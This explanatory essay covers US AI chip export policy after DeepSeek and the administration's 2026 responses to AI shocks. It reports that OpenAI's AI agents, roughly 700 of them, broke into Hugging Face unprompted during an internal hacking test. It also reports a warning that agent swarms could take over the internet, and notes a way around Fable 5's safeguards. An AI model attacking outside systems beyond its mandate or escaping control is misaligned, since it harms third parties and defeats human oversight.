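For a few months, US chip policy suggested that DeepSeek would mainly lead to restrictions on China. On 30 January 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to the national security adviser about DeepSeek and asked him to consider controls on Nvidia's H20 chip (FGS Global, 2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, making it just weak enough to export without a licence.

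On 9 April the government told Nvidia it would now need a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. The stated reason was that Chinese buyers might use them in supercomputers. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments.

A week later, on 16 April, the House committee published its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The report accused the company of sending Americans' data to China and censoring answers to suit the Communist Party. It also said DeepSeek had probably copied American models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. It concluded that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, and called for wider export controls and stronger enforcement.

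The report came too late to cause the H20 decision, though its sponsors had been pressing for restrictions on the chip since January. Biden's officials had also discussed restricting it. DeepSeek probably made the licence requirement come sooner, because it showed what Chinese engineers could do with weaker chips and gave Congress a reason to complain about them. Without DeepSeek, the administration might have acted later or used the H20 as leverage in negotiations from the start.

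Opponents of the controls drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. The Internet Governance Project argued that export controls were making Chinese companies more competitive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in May 2025 that America wins when models like DeepSeek run best on American infrastructure. Ball explained Huang's case more fully in his Statecraft interview. On this view, if China can't buy American chips, it will build its own industry and eventually sell chips to the rest of the world, so the United States should sell China some good chips while tightening controls on chipmaking machines.

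R1 doesn't settle this dispute. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, so its success is poor evidence that the stricter rules had failed. Sam Bresnick, the Georgetown researcher, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, and that they might need another year or two to have their full effect. Robert Trager pointed out that DeepSeek itself had called access to chips its biggest bottleneck. But controls that take years to work also give China time to replace the chips it can't buy.

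From May, the administration mostly loosened its controls. On 13 May it announced the repeal of Biden's diffusion rule. The rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, partly to keep chips from reaching China through third countries. Trager had expected Trump to keep it as a source of leverage, while Ball said it had sorted countries into "strange classifications that offended people". The repeal relaxed a restriction on China and also served the goal of acceleration by promoting American AI abroad. DeepSeek had no obvious part in the repeal, and the fear that it was getting smuggled chips was a reason to keep some version of the rule.

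In July the administration agreed to allow H20 sales again. Lutnick connected the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Kratsios said in the CSIS interview that each sale would need a licence and the most advanced chips would stay off limits, so this was not a "free-for-all".

To keep Chinese developers from using American chips in other countries, Kratsios wanted data centres to check who their customers were and to watch for very large training runs. He thought "multibillion-dollar" runs would be easy to spot. But DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used less than $6 million worth of chip time, so monitoring for runs of that size would probably have missed it. Kratsios did not address this problem, which may be the most awkward one DeepSeek raised for chip policy.

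Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the raw computing speed of the H20, and Biden's rules had barred it from China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for the sales, including outside testing of the chips and a limit on shipments to China relative to Nvidia's American sales. The limit resembled Ball's earlier suggestion that the government decide how many chips China could buy and how good they could be. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

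Allowing these sales loosened US restrictions on China, rather than accelerating AI development at home or making it more cautious. It gave Chinese companies legal access to much better American chips than they had when DeepSeek released R1. Trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying explain the change better than DeepSeek does, and Trump would probably have made a similar deal without DeepSeek.

China has not taken full advantage of the offer. Its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and by June 2026 Beijing was restricting purchases of American chips, which Ball counted among the year's surprises. The Chinese government was apparently willing to slow its own AI companies, at least for a while, to make them less dependent on Nvidia. That weakens Huang's argument that sales would keep China reliant on American technology. Beijing and Washington now both limit how many American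 chips DeepSeek can buy.

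## How the administration responded to later AI shocks

DeepSeek alarmed Washington because a rival had nearly caught up, which gave officials a reason to race. In 2026 the administration also faced shocks in which the danger came from American models, and these gave it a reason for caution. Its responses that year are therefore a rough test of whether the kind of shock affects policy.

### Mythos and the June order

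In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found a jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws.

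Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that by late May the White House had an executive order ready and had invited AI executives to Washington, but then abruptly postponed the signing. CADE Project's *US executive order links AI innovation with cybersecurity and national security goals* cites reports that officials had narrowed earlier proposals for stronger pre-release requirements for models. Lennett describes the postponed draft as nearly identical to the final text, so officials had probably done most of the narrowing before the postponement.

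Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It does not name Mythos, but most of its provisions concern hacking. Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

In the same 60 days, officials were to design a framework for working with developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners.

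All of this is voluntary. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The rest of the order is mainly about cyber defence. Agencies had to protect their own systems, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse where government and industry could find and fix software flaws together. Officials would also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, so the order widens access to these models as well as providing for checks on them.

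In January 2025 Trump ended developers' duty to report safety tests. Sixteen months later, he issued an executive order asking them to hand over their models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw this as a sharp change of direction, with some justification. But compliance was voluntary, and the AI Action Plan had already proposed voluntary tests. The order also covered only models that were very good at hacking. A model without that ability would not be covered even if it could help someone make a pathogen or its developers could not control it.

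### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the administration imposed a mandatory restriction. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with added safeguards, alongside a more restricted version called Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreigner access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company shut both models down for everyone.

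Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

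The department lifted the ban on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the option of reimposing the ban if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

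The ban was partly caution and partly a restriction on foreign rivals, including China. Officials acted because a safeguard might fail, which is a danger in the technology itself. But the order applied only to foreigners. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" when he lifted it. Export controllers use "diversion" to mean goods ending up with the wrong users. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes this mixture to the lack of a US safety law specific to AI, which left officials to use the law they had.

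The ban also worked against another part of the race policy, the AI Action Plan's call to sell American AI to allies. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers now described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. On 17 June, with the ban still in force, Trump and several cabinet members met the heads of leading AI companies at the G7 summit in France. They discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

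### The Hugging Face break-in

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The worry about Mythos was that criminals or foreign spies might misuse it, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company without anyone asking them to.

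On 29 July, Sinkewicz (2026) reported that the administration was considering tighter AI controls, but that Trump wanted to balance them against staying ahead of China. Five days later, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary testing framework was ready (CBS News, 2026). The companies that came to the White House on 4 August agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026).

The framework came out when it did because Trump had ordered it on 2 June with a 60-day deadline, not because of the break-in. It also wasn't designed for accidents of this kind. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test inside the company, and the government's early access covers at most the last 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners. A company could take part in the framework and still have such an accident months before the government gets access.

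The White House did not publish the framework, so few people can judge how strict it is. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that the level of hacking ability at which the framework applies to a model was also classified, and that no single department or official was in charge.

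Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They wanted Congress to write public rules to replace the existing ones, which Gioino (2026) summarised as unpredictable in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that the system was voluntary in name only, since a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a risk to national security. The June ban supports that view, because a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's best model has a good reason to volunteer.

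### Kimi K3

The closest parallel to DeepSeek came in the same month as the break-in, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba released a new model within days. Chow wrote that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. Many companies already preferred Chinese models to the stronger but more expensive ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

White House officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to steal the abilities of Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). A House committee had made much the same accusation against DeepSeek in 2025.

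If the officials were right, Kimi K3 is a weak argument for racing, because a better American model would have given Moonshot something better to copy. Speed alone would not have kept the lead. Tighter control over who can use American models might help more, and would also keep dangerous models away from criminals.

Chow wrote that, as of 22 July, Washington had yet to settle whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, how tightly to control access to the best American models, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

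In early August, Trump's advisers told companies that the voluntary tests would cover only closed models for now, according to 高. The decision did not restrict Chinese open models. It pleased Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had formed a coalition to oppose early limits on open-weight models, and it fitted the AI Action Plan's goal of making American open models the world's standard.

### The call for a slowdown

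The next challenge to the race policy came from AI companies. On 12 September Anthropic's Amodei published an essay warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. OpenAI's Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to Garekar.

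Trump refused, telling reporters on a trip to Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins". He added that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. On 14 September he called the companies' concerns "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's Huang, who was on stage at a conference. He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

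Trump and Sacks, by then his former AI czar, gave reasons that are hard to reconcile, since a strict rule is unlikely to both ruin an industry's leaders and protect them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks suspected "regulatory capture", echoing Vance's warning about incumbents who ask for rules.

Sacks also made a better argument. He wrote that if companies found their own unreleased models frightening, they could slow down without anyone's permission. They already had a selfish reason to, he argued, because they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Amodei answered that one company acting alone would not be enough. A company that pauses may lose ground to others that don't, which is the same argument the administration makes about China.

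Two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump met with some of the same executives. At the White House on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), to keep models from hacking other systems, and to accept outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board committee. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

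The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. Still, the accord covers a new subject, because in it the companies acknowledged that models might hack by themselves, whereas Trump's June order dealt with people who might misuse AI to hack.

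On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using the term he had just ordered the government to adopt in place of "AI". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Other members include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group coordinates federal work on AI and consults companies, consumers and religious organisations. Trump said its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests. He did not say that it could test models or stop their release.

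His language softened in November. Reuters reported that early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had moved from "hoax" to conceding that there was something to manage, without committing to any rule.

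### Whether the kind of shock mattered

After Mythos, the administration set up tests for American models and then forced one company to withdraw two of them. After Kimi K3, it accused a Chinese company of theft and left open models out of its tests. Trump dismissed Amodei's warning, although it was also about danger. Officials seem to have responded much more readily to a hacking ability that already existed, and that foreign spies could use, than to a forecast that AI might escape human control.

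The comparison with 2025 is loose. Models had become far more capable, so officials might have wanted to test them even without a shock. The shocks also overlapped, with the break-in and Kimi K3 coming in the same month, when the testing framework was already nearly finished. Elections were due in November, and Garekar reports that voters were turning against AI and data centres, which could explain Trump's softer tone as well as any new evidence could. Mythos is also hard to categorise, because it was both a danger and proof of the American lead.

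One reading of the year is that the race policy held, and that Trump took precautions where they would do little to slow the race. He signed no licensing rule, opposed legislation and refused to slow down, and he opened the June order by boasting that his administration would not "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation. The accord and the testing framework depend on companies' consent, and the task force has no announced power over them.

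The other reading gives more weight to what officials did in June. The Commerce Department cut off access to a model for what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people because the model's safeguards might fail, then restored access with conditions. OpenAI then held back its own model at officials' request. According to 高, officials approved GPT-5.6's first users one at a time. These interventions went further than Biden's reporting rule because officials decided who could use a finished product. They also slowed two of the leading American companies for a few weeks.

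Both readings are partly right. The administration's rules barely changed, but its willingness to intervene in individual cases changed a great deal. Developers may be less comfortable with case-by-case intervention than with written rules, since they can't read the standard in advance. Such intervention is also easy to undo. Lutnick imposed the ban with one letter and withdrew it with another, and neither required a vote in Congress or a published test result.
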